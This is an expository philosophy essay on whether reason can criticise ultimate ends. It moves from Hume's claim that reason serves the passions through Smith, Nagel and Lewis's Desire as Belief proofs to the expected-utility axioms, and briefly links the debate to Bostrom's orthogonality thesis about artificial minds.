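# Can Reason Criticise Ultimate Ends? Procedural and Content Rationality from Hume to the Orthogonality Thesis

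## What does it mean for reason to criticise an end?

People use practical reason to work out what to do and theoretical reason to work out what to believe. Philosophers mostly agree that reason can find fault with a choice of means. For example, someone who wants to catch the nine o'clock train and leaves home at half past nine has made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether reason can also find fault with what a person wants in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* frames the question as whether the norms that bind people when they deliberate give them any way to criticise their ends, or are purely instrumental.

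David Hume is the philosopher usually associated with the view that perverse preferences can be perfectly rational. In *The Oxford Handbook of Rationality*, Mele and Rawling (2004) name Immanuel Kant as the figure most associated with denying this, at least where the preferences lead to immoral action. The dispute now also applies to artificial minds. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he proposed with such minds in view, is roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. At first sight, this resembles Hume's view.

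### Ultimate and instrumental ends

A woman gets up early to catch a bus to the dentist because her tooth hurts. Catching the bus and seeing the dentist are instrumental ends. She wants each because it helps to bring about something else, and if the pain had gone overnight, she would have stayed in bed. Relief from the pain is an ultimate end, which Bostrom calls a "final goal". She wants it for its own sake, and if asked why, she would probably have no further reason to give. The same thing can be both kinds of end, as when someone who enjoys walking also walks to get to work.

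Instrumental ends are easy to criticise because they depend on beliefs. If someone wants to catch a bus only because she mistakenly believes it goes to her destination, she will drop the wish once she learns the route. It is harder to say whether reason can criticise what she still wants after correcting every error of that sort.

### Procedure and content

Procedural rationality is conformity to rules that relate a person's attitudes to one another, to evidence and to action, whatever the attitudes are about. Content rationality, which much of the literature calls "substantive rationality", is the reasonableness of what the person believes or wants.

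In their chapter of Mele and Rawling's handbook, Brad Hooker and Bart Streumer use the case of a man called Jack to show how the two views differ about desires. Jack has a disease that will kill him in thirty years unless he takes a certain medicine now. The medicine would cure him completely, without side effects. He knows all this but has no desire to take it. If he wants to get married next year and believes that he can't unless he takes the medicine, he could reason from his existing beliefs and desires to wanting it. Proceduralists, as Hooker and Streumer call them, and substantivists can both criticise him for failing to do so. But if he has no wedding plans, and no other belief or desire that might lead him to want the medicine, proceduralists hold that he is not open to rational criticism. Substantivists hold that he still is, because he lacks a desire that someone in his position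 ought to have.

Hooker and Streumer deliberately leave open what it takes to "rationally reach" a desire, because proceduralists disagree about it. On a narrow reading, Jack can rationally reach a new desire only by finding a means to something he already wants. On a broader reading, he can also do so by vividly and repeatedly considering all the facts about how his disease will end. The broader the reading, the fewer cases proceduralists and substantivists disagree about. But they still disagree about any possible Jack who considers all of this and remains indifferent. Substantivists typically think that reason rules out some desires as well as requiring others. Their best-known example of a desire that reason rules out comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who describes a person wanting a saucer of mud for no further purpose.

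People can make a procedural criticism without taking sides on the subject matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will reject the first belief, an anarcho-capitalist will reject the second, and someone agnostic about politics may have no view of either. All three can agree that Ravi should not hold both. Philosophers now call this kind of coherence among attitudes "structural rationality". It is somewhat narrower than procedural rationality, which also covers how a person responds to evidence.

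Not everyone accepts this division, so a reader has to check what a given author means by "rationality". Some philosophers reserve the word for coherence and deny that responding well to reasons is a kind of rationality. Others think that the two, properly understood, are the same. According to *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021), the idea that rationality is about responding to reasons dominated the late twentieth century, then lost support under criticism, and has recently recovered.

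The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's use of "procedural" and "substantive" is especially easy to confuse with the one here. In Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), behaviour is substantively rational when it is suited to achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. The substantively rational answer is the diet itself, and there is only one. Procedural rationality concerns the method of finding it, and the method matters a great deal when nobody could compute the best solution in a reasonable time. Thorstad (2022), in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, accordingly reads Simon's move from substantive to procedural rationality as a move from attitudes to processes of inquiry.

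Simon takes the goal as given in both substantive and procedural rationality. A poisoner who works out the cheapest lethal dose is substantively rational in Simon's sense, but a substantivist in Hooker and Streumer's sense might well call his aim contrary to reason. So an economist who assumes that firms or consumers are "substantively rational" has said nothing about whether their ends are worth having.

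### Probability, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists have an exact way of stating how beliefs and desires should combine in a choice. They represent how confident a person is of something by a probability, a number between 0 and 1, and how strongly she prefers an outcome by a utility, which can be any number. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

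EU(act) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The standard rule is to choose an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative.

The dentist offers the woman with the toothache a cheap filling, which she thinks has a 0.7 chance of ending the pain, or an expensive crown, which she thinks has a 0.95 chance. Her utilities are as follows.

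| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Pain gone, money kept | 100 |
| Pain gone, money spent | 80 |
| Pain stays, money kept | 0 |
| Pain stays, money spent | −20 |

The filling has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The crown has 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−20) = 75. She should choose the crown, but the margin is small. If she had given the filling a 0.8 chance of success, its expected utility would have been higher, at 80.

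These numbers represent preferences, not pleasure, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. Multiplying all four by ten, or adding fifty to each, still leaves the crown ahead, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is hotter. Mele and Rawling point out that decision theorists neither assume that rational agents pursue their own interest nor require anyone to do the sums explicitly.

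Now imagine a man with the same tooth, options and probabilities, who also likes to save money but wants the pain to continue. He gives 100 to keeping both the pain and the money, 80 to keeping the pain and spending the money, 0 to losing the pain and keeping the money, and −20 to losing both. The filling has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, and the crown has 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × (−20) = −15. He should choose the filling, and his arithmetic is as good as hers. A critic who thinks he is irrational in some way will have to appeal either to the coherence of his preferences or to something about pain.

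### Absurd beliefs without a faulty step

The same division applies to belief. Under conditionalisation, the usual procedural rule for learning, a person who learns evidence *e* should make her new probability for a hypothesis *h* equal to her old probability for *h* given *e*, which is P(*h* and *e*) divided by P(*e*). Bayes' theorem is the standard tool for calculating this. Simon remarks that the result ought to depend on the person's prior probabilities as well as on the evidence. He cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which the subjects' estimates seemed not to depend on the priors. That is a procedural fault, and one can identify it without considering what the subjects were estimating.

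But a person can also apply the rule perfectly and start from somewhere strange. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a problem of this kind vivid. Pick a future date, say the start of 2050. A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has looked at so far is green, and so every one of them is grue as well. Most of us conclude that all emeralds are green. Somebody who concludes that all emeralds are grue expects the stones that miners first bring up in 2050 to be blue. (He doesn't expect any stone to change colour.)

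Suppose he begins with a probability of 0.90 that all emeralds are grue, 0.09 that all are green, and 0.01 that their colours are a random mixture. He then examines a thousand emeralds, and all are green. The probability of the mixture hypothesis falls almost to zero. The other two hypotheses both predicted every observation with certainty, so their probabilities are now roughly 0.91 and 0.09, and the odds between them stay at ten to one. Examining more emeralds before 2050 will not change those odds. A green emerald found in 2050 will refute the grue hypothesis, but if he reserved some probability for a version that uses 2060 instead, he can move to that one.

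The date in the definition of "grue" does not show that he has broken a rule, because, as Goodman pointed out, whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before 2050 and to green things not examined before then. A speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2050 and otherwise bleen. To prefer "green", one seems to need a view about which properties are fit to generalise from, which the probability rules do not supply.

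An agent who expects the future to reverse the past is stranger still. Suppose he is about to eat his first two loaves of bread. He gives probability 0.1 to both nourishing him, 0.1 to neither, and 0.4 to each of the two mixed cases, so his initial probability that the second loaf will nourish him is 0.5. If the first loaf nourishes him, conditionalisation lowers that probability to 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The same reasoning would be sensible when drawing cards from a pack, since each ace removed makes the next card less likely to be an ace. If he also reasons this way about his own predictions, their repeated failure won't correct him, because he will think a method that has always failed is likely to work next time.

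Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a study of David Lewis's theory of belief and desire, mentions both agents to make the point that where an agent ends up after updating depends partly on where it started. Epistemologists are generally more willing than theorists of action to require more than coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they now widely reject purely coherentist theories of rational belief, and the orthodox view among them is that a person who fails to respond to her evidence is irrational. But the believer in grue does respond to his evidence in a way, so criticising him requires the further claim that a thousand green emeralds support "green" over "grue". Someone might accept that claim and still deny that anything comparable holds for desires.

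### Three verdicts on a desire

People who criticise a desire may mean that it is unintelligible, so that we cannot make sense of anyone having it. They may mean that it is irrational, so that a person falls short of a standard of reason by having it. Or they may mean that it is morally wrong. People often make more than one of these criticisms of the same desire, which makes it easy to confuse them.

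Hooker and Streumer describe a man, Steve, who is cool, self-disciplined and very good at getting what he thinks important. He could massively reduce the suffering of innocent people by pushing a button in front of him, which would take a millisecond. He knows this and has no desire to push it, and no amount of vivid information would give him one. Few people would hesitate to condemn Steve, and his indifference isn't hard to understand. Calling him irrational is more awkward, because he manages his life so well by his own standards. Kantians argue that immorality is a failure of reason, and perhaps they are right, but they need that argument because showing that Steve is immoral does not by itself show that he is irrational.

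A desire can also be irrational without being wicked or unintelligible. Most people would consider it irrational for a man with no dependants to want to bet his life savings on a horse, but nobody need think him wicked, and everyone can understand why he would like to win.

The saucer of mud is harmless, so whatever is wrong with wanting it is unlikely to be moral. Hooker and Streumer report that substantivists would call the desire "rationally criticizable (or indeed unintelligible)", but these are different criticisms. Calling someone irrational for wanting something assumes that he wants it. If we can't make sense of anyone wanting it, perhaps we have misdescribed him and there is no such desire to criticise. Donald Davidson, whom Mele and Rawling quote, had a related worry that if we ascribe incoherence too glibly, we remove the background of rationality that any diagnosis of irrationality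 needs. One could reply that unintelligibility is just the most extreme form of irrationality, but that would also need an argument.

Hooker and Streumer note that a person can be open to rational criticism without being irrational, because the word "irrational" is properly reserved for severe criticism. Having a reason also differs from being rational. Derek Parfit, a leading substantivist, holds that facts provide our reasons, while the rationality of our desires and acts depends on our beliefs (Parfit 2001). If Lois's fish contains salmonella and she has no way of knowing it, she has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does. T. M. Scanlon goes further. He thinks a person fails to be rational only when he recognises a reason and it doesn't affect him in the right way. On that view, Steve has a very strong reason to push the button, but his failure to see it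 is not a failure of rationality. So a philosopher can accept that there are reasons against certain ultimate ends, whatever the agent wants, and still deny that people who have those ends are irrational.

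## Why did Hume hold that reason cannot set ends?

The best-known argument for putting ultimate ends beyond reason is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume attacks the common idea that people are virtuous to the extent that their reason overcomes their passions. Mattey's commentary on the section traces this idea back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates. Hume argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion over what to do. By "passion" he means any desire or aversion, including ones so quiet that people barely notice them.

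### Why reason alone moves nobody

Hume thinks people reason in two ways. In demonstration they work out how ideas relate to one another, as in arithmetic. In probable reasoning they learn from experience what causes what. He then asks whether either could produce an action by itself.

Hume thinks demonstration clearly can't motivate action by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay off the debt. If he didn't care about paying, or about anything else that depended on the total, knowing it wouldn't move him to act. Arithmetic affects what people do only by helping them judge causes and effects.

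Probable reasoning shows people what will hurt or help them, but on Hume's account it only directs motives they already have. The woman with the toothache dislikes the pain, and her dislike spreads to whatever she thinks is prolonging it, while her wish for relief spreads to the dentist and the bus. If she changes her mind about what causes what, she will act differently, but her motive will still come from her aversion to pain. If she were indifferent both to a cause and to its effect, learning that they were connected would give her no motive.

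He infers from this that reason cannot oppose a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. If reason could supply that contrary impulse, it could also move a person when no passion stood in the way, and he has just argued that it can't. So whatever opposes a passion must be another passion. This is the context of his famous remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

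Hume's conclusion depends heavily on his list of what reason does. If reasoning consists only of comparing ideas and discovering causes, it follows fairly quickly that nobody could reason her way to an ultimate end from nothing. A Kantian will reply that the list is too short, and Hume doesn't argue in this section that it is complete.

Hume also says that people feel an aversion to anything they expect to cause them pain. An expectation is a belief, so here a belief produces a passion, which complicates his account. He presumably thinks that it does so only in creatures already disposed to dislike pain. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether this disposition has to be a desire or could instead be part of understanding what pain is like. This question comes back in the modern debate.

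### Why a passion can't be false

Hume also supports his conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on the one about impulses. He says that something is contrary to reason when it conflicts with the truth, and that an idea conflicts with the truth when it is a bad copy of what it represents. But a passion isn't a copy of anything. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to a further object than does his being thirsty, ill, or over five feet tall. A passion therefore can't be false, so it can't be contrary to reason.

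Hume therefore holds that a passion can be unreasonable only through a judgement that comes with it, which can happen in two ways. The person may believe in something that doesn't exist, as when a child fears a monster under the bed. Or she may choose means that won't achieve her end because she has misjudged what causes what. He adds that even in these cases only the judgement is unreasonable, strictly speaking, though the passion can loosely be called so. In his own example, he wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and the longing stops once someone convinces him that it doesn't.

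If neither mistake is present, reason can neither justify the passion nor condemn it. Hume gives three examples of preferences that he says are not contrary to reason: preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, and preferring what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater. He uses the second to show that reason doesn't demand selfishness, and the third to deny that it demands even ordinary prudence. People usually quote only the first, which makes Hume sound like a defender of selfishness. He isn't recommending any of these preferences. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he bases morality on sentiment, so he can find a man monstrous for caring more about his finger than about the world, but he can't accuse him of bad reasoning.

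The weakest part of the argument is the claim that passions have no objects. The woman's desire for relief is about her tooth, and anger is nearly always anger at someone. Some philosophers even hold that to want a thing is to see it as good. But Hume could concede that passions have objects and keep most of his point. In wanting the pain to stop, the woman isn't asserting that it has stopped, so her desire isn't mistaken just because the tooth still hurts.

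A more serious worry is that Hume equates being contrary to reason with being false or resting on something false. But even a true belief can be unreasonable. If a dream convinces a man that his brother is in Lisbon, his belief is unreasonable even if his brother is there. Hume's test can also count a reasonable desire as unreasonable. If Lois wants to eat her fish because she sensibly but wrongly thinks it is safe, her desire fails the test, but Parfit would say that she isn't irrational. So even if no desire can be false, some desires might still be unreasonable. To rule this out, Hume would also have to show that nothing supports desires in the way that evidence supports beliefs, which his opponents deny.

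Hume needs to explain why people seem to experience reason fighting passion, as when someone longs for another drink but turns it down, thinking of tomorrow. He answers that some passions are calm, and that people mistake them for reason because both produce little feeling. The calm passions include instincts such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children, as well as a general desire for good and aversion to evil. On his account, what we call strength of mind is the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones.

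This is good psychology and may well be correct, but it is hard to see what observation would count against it. By Hume's own account, people know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel. So whenever someone acts against everything she feels like doing, he can say that a calm passion moved her.

### Did Hume think anyone ought to take the means?

Philosophers commonly use "Humean" for the view that reason requires people to take effective means to their ends and requires nothing more. In 1995 Elijah Millgram and Jean Hampton each argued, in separate papers, that Hume himself held no such view. Millgram reads him as a sceptic about practical reasoning altogether. If passions and volitions represent nothing, then they can't be the conclusions of good or bad arguments, and this goes for a desire for the means as much as for a desire for the end. Hampton argues that Hume gives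 a causal account of how beliefs about means redirect desires, and that nowhere in the account is there an authoritative rule that people ought to follow. (Christine Korsgaard has a similar complaint, which she uses in building her own theory of agency.)

The traditional reading has some support, since Hume lists choosing insufficient means as one way to be unreasonable and says that reason "ought" to serve the passions. But the fault he finds in choosing insufficient means is a false belief about causes. Jack might want to marry, know that he must take his medicine first, and still have no desire to take it. Hooker and Streumer's proceduralists say that he is then open to rational criticism. On Hume's test, reason has nothing to criticise, because Jack has made no false judgement about what exists or what causes what.

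Hume might reply that there could be no such person. He says that passions yield to reason "without any opposition" the moment we see that the means won't work, and he seems to think that desire for an end spreads just as automatically to means that will. If Jack doesn't want the medicine, then either he hasn't made the connection between the medicine and his end, or some other passion is stronger. But this reply makes things worse for the traditional reading, because a requirement that nobody could knowingly break is hardly a requirement.

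The sceptical reading seems to fit the text better, particularly Hume's remark that the passion itself is never really unreasonable. If that reading is right, someone who thinks that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but places no requirements on the ends themselves, can't just cite Hume in support. She has to explain where the requirement about means comes from, and her opponents will then ask why the same source doesn't supply requirements about ends.

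### Direction of fit

The modern descendant of the argument about impulses is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. Its standard defence is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). *Une croyance nommée désir* (Engel, 2015) summarises Smith's theory as holding that a person's reason for acting must consist of at least a desire and a belief that the act will satisfy it, and that the two are distinct states. In principle any belief can go with any desire.

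Smith relies on a distinction between beliefs and desires that people usually explain with an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective can correct his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper can't, because his mistake is in what he bought. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation* gives the usual definition, that beliefs function to represent how the world is and desires function to get the world to fit them. Smith explains this by what each state tends to do. If someone believes the door is shut and then sees it open, the belief tends to disappear. If she wants it shut and sees it open, the desire tends to stay, and she tends to get up and shut it.

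To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit, and to be in such a state is to desire something. So anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. This argument doesn't depend on Hume's claim that passions represent nothing, since a desire can be about something in the way that the shopper's list is about butter just as much as the detective's is.

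Some philosophers object that a single state might be both a belief and a desire. The belief that it would be good to help a neighbour has to fit the facts about what is good, and perhaps the same state also disposes the person to help. This isn't contradictory, because what has to fit the world (helping would be good) is different from what the world has to fit (I help). Such states are called "besires". Humeans usually reply that either part can always exist without the other. Someone who is badly depressed may still believe that it would be good to help but have no inclination to do it. This shows that some beliefs about what is good don't motivate, but it is less clear whether it shows that none ever does.

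Thomas Nagel made the more important point before Smith, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel grants that whenever someone acts intentionally, we can say that she wanted to do what she did. But some desires come over people, as hunger does, while people arrive at others by thinking. Someone who finds the fridge empty comes to want to go shopping, and we can explain this desire in the same way as the shopping itself. A Humean can accept that example, since the desire to shop depends on hunger. Nagel thinks that prudence is different. Suppose that a man books a dental check-up because he believes that otherwise he'll be in pain next year, though he feels nothing about that pain now. We can say that he wants to avoid it, but on Nagel's view we say so only because the thought of the pain moved him. The desire results from his being moved by a reason, so it can't also be what made the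 thought a reason for him.

A Humean will answer that the man must already have cared about his future, through what Hume calls a calm passion, or the thought of the pain would not have moved him. The ordinary facts don't decide between this view and Nagel's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes someone who judges that she should keep a promise rather than stop to help a stranger, and who then changes her mind. Ordinarily her motivation changes too. Nagel's side holds that the new judgement has moved her, while the Humean holds that she wanted all along to do whatever was right and has only learned what that is.

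Smith's argument can't settle this, because it concerns the state a person is in when she acts, not how she got there. To rule out Nagel's view, a Humean needs the further principle that reasoning never leads to a new desire unless it starts from an old one. The argument from direction of fit doesn't establish that principle. Nor did Smith think his argument put desires beyond rational criticism. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, quote him as saying that Humeans needn't deny that reason may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. If so, the Humean theory of motivation could be true even if Hume was wrong about the finger. The man who prefers the end of the world would be moved by a desire, as everyone is, but that desire would be contrary to reason.

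### Desire as belief

David Lewis tried to get a different kind of Humean result from the mathematics of rational choice. *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, starts with a department that has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of yours, sensible and good company. Meane is the opposite in every way, but he is a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane, because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for him to get the job. A belief about what is good seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that desires can be warm, like your desire for Neiss's company, or cold, like your desire to hire the best candidate, and that nobody ever claimed that only warm desires can move people.

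Cold desires are very close to Hume's calm passions and are open to the same suspicion. Lewis says we may use "desire" for the whole range of states that move us. He accepts that this may make Humeanism trivially true, but replies that a trivial truth is still a truth. Adrian Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, retorts that we may use words any way we like, as Humpty Dumpty observed. Lewis then tries to refute the view that we cannot believe something good without desiring it. Piper complains that this view is hard to assess because he cites no philosopher who holds it or defends it at any length. She adds that a person can surely believe that a fairer distribution of resources would be good and still want to keep her own unfair share.

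That is a fair objection to a claim about people in general. But Lewis's target is better understood as a claim about rational people, and he states it exactly. Let A be any proposition, such as "Neiss gets the job". Let Å (which Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, pronounces "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. Let V(A) be how strongly a person desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P(Å) be her probability for Å. Desire as Belief is the thesis that for every rational person and every A,

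V(A) = P(Å)

If this were true, then anyone who became more confident that something was good would, if rational, want it more by exactly the same amount. Lewis argues that no one who learns from evidence in the normal way could keep the two matched. His 1988 proof uses evidence that makes A more or less likely without settling it, and shows that V(A) and P(Å) then change according to formulas of different forms. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) reproduces a simpler proof from Lewis's sequel, *Desire as Belief II* (1996). In the sequel, Lewis called his earlier proof needlessly complicated.

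The simpler proof needs one more assumption, that finding out A is true doesn't change how much a rational person values A. Critics call this Invariance. The proof runs as follows.

1. By Desire as Belief, V(A) equals P(Å).
2. When she learns A, her probability for Å becomes her old probability for Å given A. This is just conditionalisation.
3. Desire as Belief still applies to her, so V(A) now equals P(Å given A).
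4. By Invariance, V(A) hasn't changed. So P(Å) = P(Å given A).

In other words, A and Å must be independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Because the thesis still applies to her after she learns anything, they must stay independent whatever she learns, but they won't. Suppose that she gives each a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent. Then a colleague who knows how the vote went tells her, "Either they've hired Neiss or they've missed a chance to do something good." She has learned exactly that A or Å is true.

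| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| Neiss hired, and hiring him is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss hired, and hiring him is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss not hired, and hiring him is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss not hired, and hiring him is not good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her probability that hiring Neiss is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so Desire as Belief now sets V(A) at 2/3. But if she supposes that he was hired, the remark gives her no evidence about whether hiring him was good, so her probability given A is still 1/2. If she then learned that he had been hired, Desire as Belief would set V(A) at 1/2, whereas Invariance requires V(A) to stay at 2/3. Other evidence makes the gap wider. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use the case of learning that A and Å aren't both true. In the present example, P(Å) would then be 1/3 and P(Å given A) would be 0. Lewis concludes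 that we should keep conditionalisation and give up Desire as Belief.

### Which assumption should go?

The proof is valid, so its critics have to reject one of its assumptions. Bradley and List point out that the colleague's remark mixes fact with value. If a person's opinions about plain facts are independent of her opinions about what is good, and she learns only plain facts, then Desire as Belief and Invariance never conflict over those facts. But this independence often fails, because people constantly take facts as evidence of value. If the committee usually chooses well, the news that it chose Neiss is some reason to think that choosing him was good. Bradley and List accept this, and say that in such cases we should expect people's valuations to change, so Invariance loses its appeal.

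Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance is false anyway. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using, a proposition's desirability is often understood as how welcome it would be as news. A 2015 draft of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives the example of surviving the day. If you are almost certain that you will survive, hearing it confirmed is hardly news, though hearing the opposite would be devastating. Suppose that surviving is 100 units better than dying and that no news scores 0. When survival is an even bet, the news that you'll live is worth 50. When survival is 99 per cent likely, the same news is worth 1, and the news that you'll die is worth −99. Once you have learned that you will survive, hearing it again is worth nothing.

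This is correct for news, but it doesn't defeat Lewis's argument. One could instead give each possible world a fixed score, say 100 if you live and 0 if you die, and let the value of no news change with your probabilities. Then surviving is worth 100 however likely it is, and Invariance holds. The 2015 draft mentions this option but calls it a non-standard interpretation. Yet Stefánsson reports in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce both assume Invariance or something close to it. Fixed scores also seem more natural if the question is how good it would be for Neiss to get the job, rather than how exciting it would be to hear about it.

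Lewis had his own defence of Invariance, which the 2015 draft quotes. He imagines a possibility described so completely that the description includes what is good. In his example, pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to be in agony for ever. He says he has to value this case highly, since by hypothesis it is good, even though he is certain that pain is not good. Learning more can't change the value of such a case, because nothing is left to learn. The draft objects that the description would have to say that the whole possibility, including this very verdict, would be good, and that believing ordinary claims about goodness doesn't commit anyone to accepting propositions of that sort. This objection seems reasonable.

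Campbell takes the opposite approach. He grants Invariance and argues that Lewis has misunderstood what Å must be. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good if a good state of affairs obtained, so by Desire as Belief V(H) is 1 and V(not H) is 0. Campbell combines this with Lewis's own rule for averaging values and derives that V(A) must equal P(H given A). Since V(A) also equals P(Å), it follows that

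P(Å) = P(H given A)

So "A is good" is a conditional, something like "if A is true, a good state of affairs obtains". The table above is then illegitimate, because it treats Å as a further fact that could be true or false alongside A. If P(Å) is already conditional on A, learning A can't change it, and A and Å stay independent whatever else we learn.

But Campbell admits that Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can behave like this. Suppose that P(Å) equals P(H given A) whatever the person learns. If she learned H, P(H given A) would be 1, and so P(Å) would be 1. If she learned that H was false, both would be 0. So her present probability for Å must be P(H) × 1 + P(not H) × 0, which is P(H). The same holds for nearly any A, so she values almost everything equally, including a toothache and its cure. Campbell replies that this is a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that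 philosophers dispute whether the 1976 results are right. Both points are true, but the first doesn't help defend Desire as Belief.

One way to escape both of Lewis's arguments is to let the content of "A is good" (the proposition Å) change with the state of mind of the person considering it. Hájek and Pettit show that his proofs then fail, because the proofs hold Å fixed while the probabilities change. Lewis had anticipated the idea and called it too easy. With no restriction on Å, some proposition will nearly always have the right probability, but nothing entitles us to call it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that a solution can be easy and still succeed, and that several respectable theories of ethics do make goodness depend partly on the attitudes of the person judging. They may be right, but someone who wanted beliefs about the good to correct her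 desires will be uneasy if what she means by "good" changes with those desires.

Simple Desire as Belief has a problem even without Lewis's proof, because it treats goodness as all or nothing. In Bradley and Stefánsson's counterexample, which the 2015 draft works out in detail, your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so on this view V(Ann is saved) must be close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving her alone, so the probability that saving both would be good would have to be close to 2, which is impossible. If you were 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be, your desire to save both could be only about 5 per cent stronger than your desire to save Ann.

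Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a better formula, on which a rational person desires a thing A to the extent of its expected goodness. To calculate this, we multiply each degree of goodness the world might have by the probability that the world has that degree given A, and add up the results. Saving both friends can then easily be twice as desirable as saving one. Broome argues that this formula is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. They differ over whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, as Humeans believe.

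Lewis left room for a view of this kind. In his 1996 paper he considered the thesis that V(A) equals P(G given A) for every rational person, where G says that something objectively good happens and is the same proposition for everyone. Campbell notes that Lewis called this a comparatively simple and unproblematic version of anti-Humeanism and did not try to refute it. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases, so a defender would have to give up one of the three. The thesis is also much more ambitious than the one Lewis did attack, because it implies that two rational people with the same probabilities must have the same ultimate ends. The man who wants his toothache to continue would then either have different beliefs from the woman who wants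 hers to stop, perhaps about whether pain is bad, or be irrational.

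## Do the rules of rational choice limit what one may want?

A decision theorist would normally not object to the man who wants his toothache to continue, as long as his preferences are consistent. John Broome calls this position moderate Humeanism. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he says that all Humeans think no single preference can be irrational. Extreme Humeans accept only this claim, while moderate ones add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. On the moderate view, people shouldn't prefer a worse means to their own ends over a better one, and their preferences should be consistent. Decision theory is supposed to specify what consistency requires.

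### Four axioms and a collection of mud

The standard account goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, builds the theory on four axioms, which in words are roughly these:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
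- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when someone mixes the same chance of some third prospect into both.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B in her eyes, and some other gamble between them is worse.

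If her preferences satisfy all four, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Her preferences fix these utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

Suppose a collector's utility is the number of saucers of mud she owns, so she ranks prospects by the average number of saucers they would bring her. Any two averages can be compared, which gives her Completeness, and numbers are ordered, which gives her Transitivity. She satisfies Independence because mixing the same third prospect into two others in equal proportion shrinks the gap between their averages but never reverses it. She also satisfies Continuity. If the possible outcomes are ten saucers, four and none, she prefers an even chance of ten or none, which averages five, to a certain four. She prefers the certain four to a 30 per cent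 chance of ten, which averages three. She therefore breaks none of the axioms, even though she would accept any harm to the rest of the world for one more saucer.

The same argument works for outcomes other than mud. If the possible outcomes are assigned any numbers, an agent who ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers will satisfy the axioms. So the axioms can't rule out any ranking of a finite list of outcomes, however horrible or silly the top outcome is.

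They do rule out some ways of handling risk. Suppose a second collector, who cares less about each extra saucer, prefers three saucers for certain to an 80 per cent chance of four. If having none counts as zero, her utility for three must be more than 0.8 times her utility for four. Dividing both sides by four shows that a 25 per cent chance of three must be worth more to her than a 20 per cent chance of four. If she prefers the 20 per cent chance of four, she violates Independence. Many people choose this way when the prizes are sums of money.

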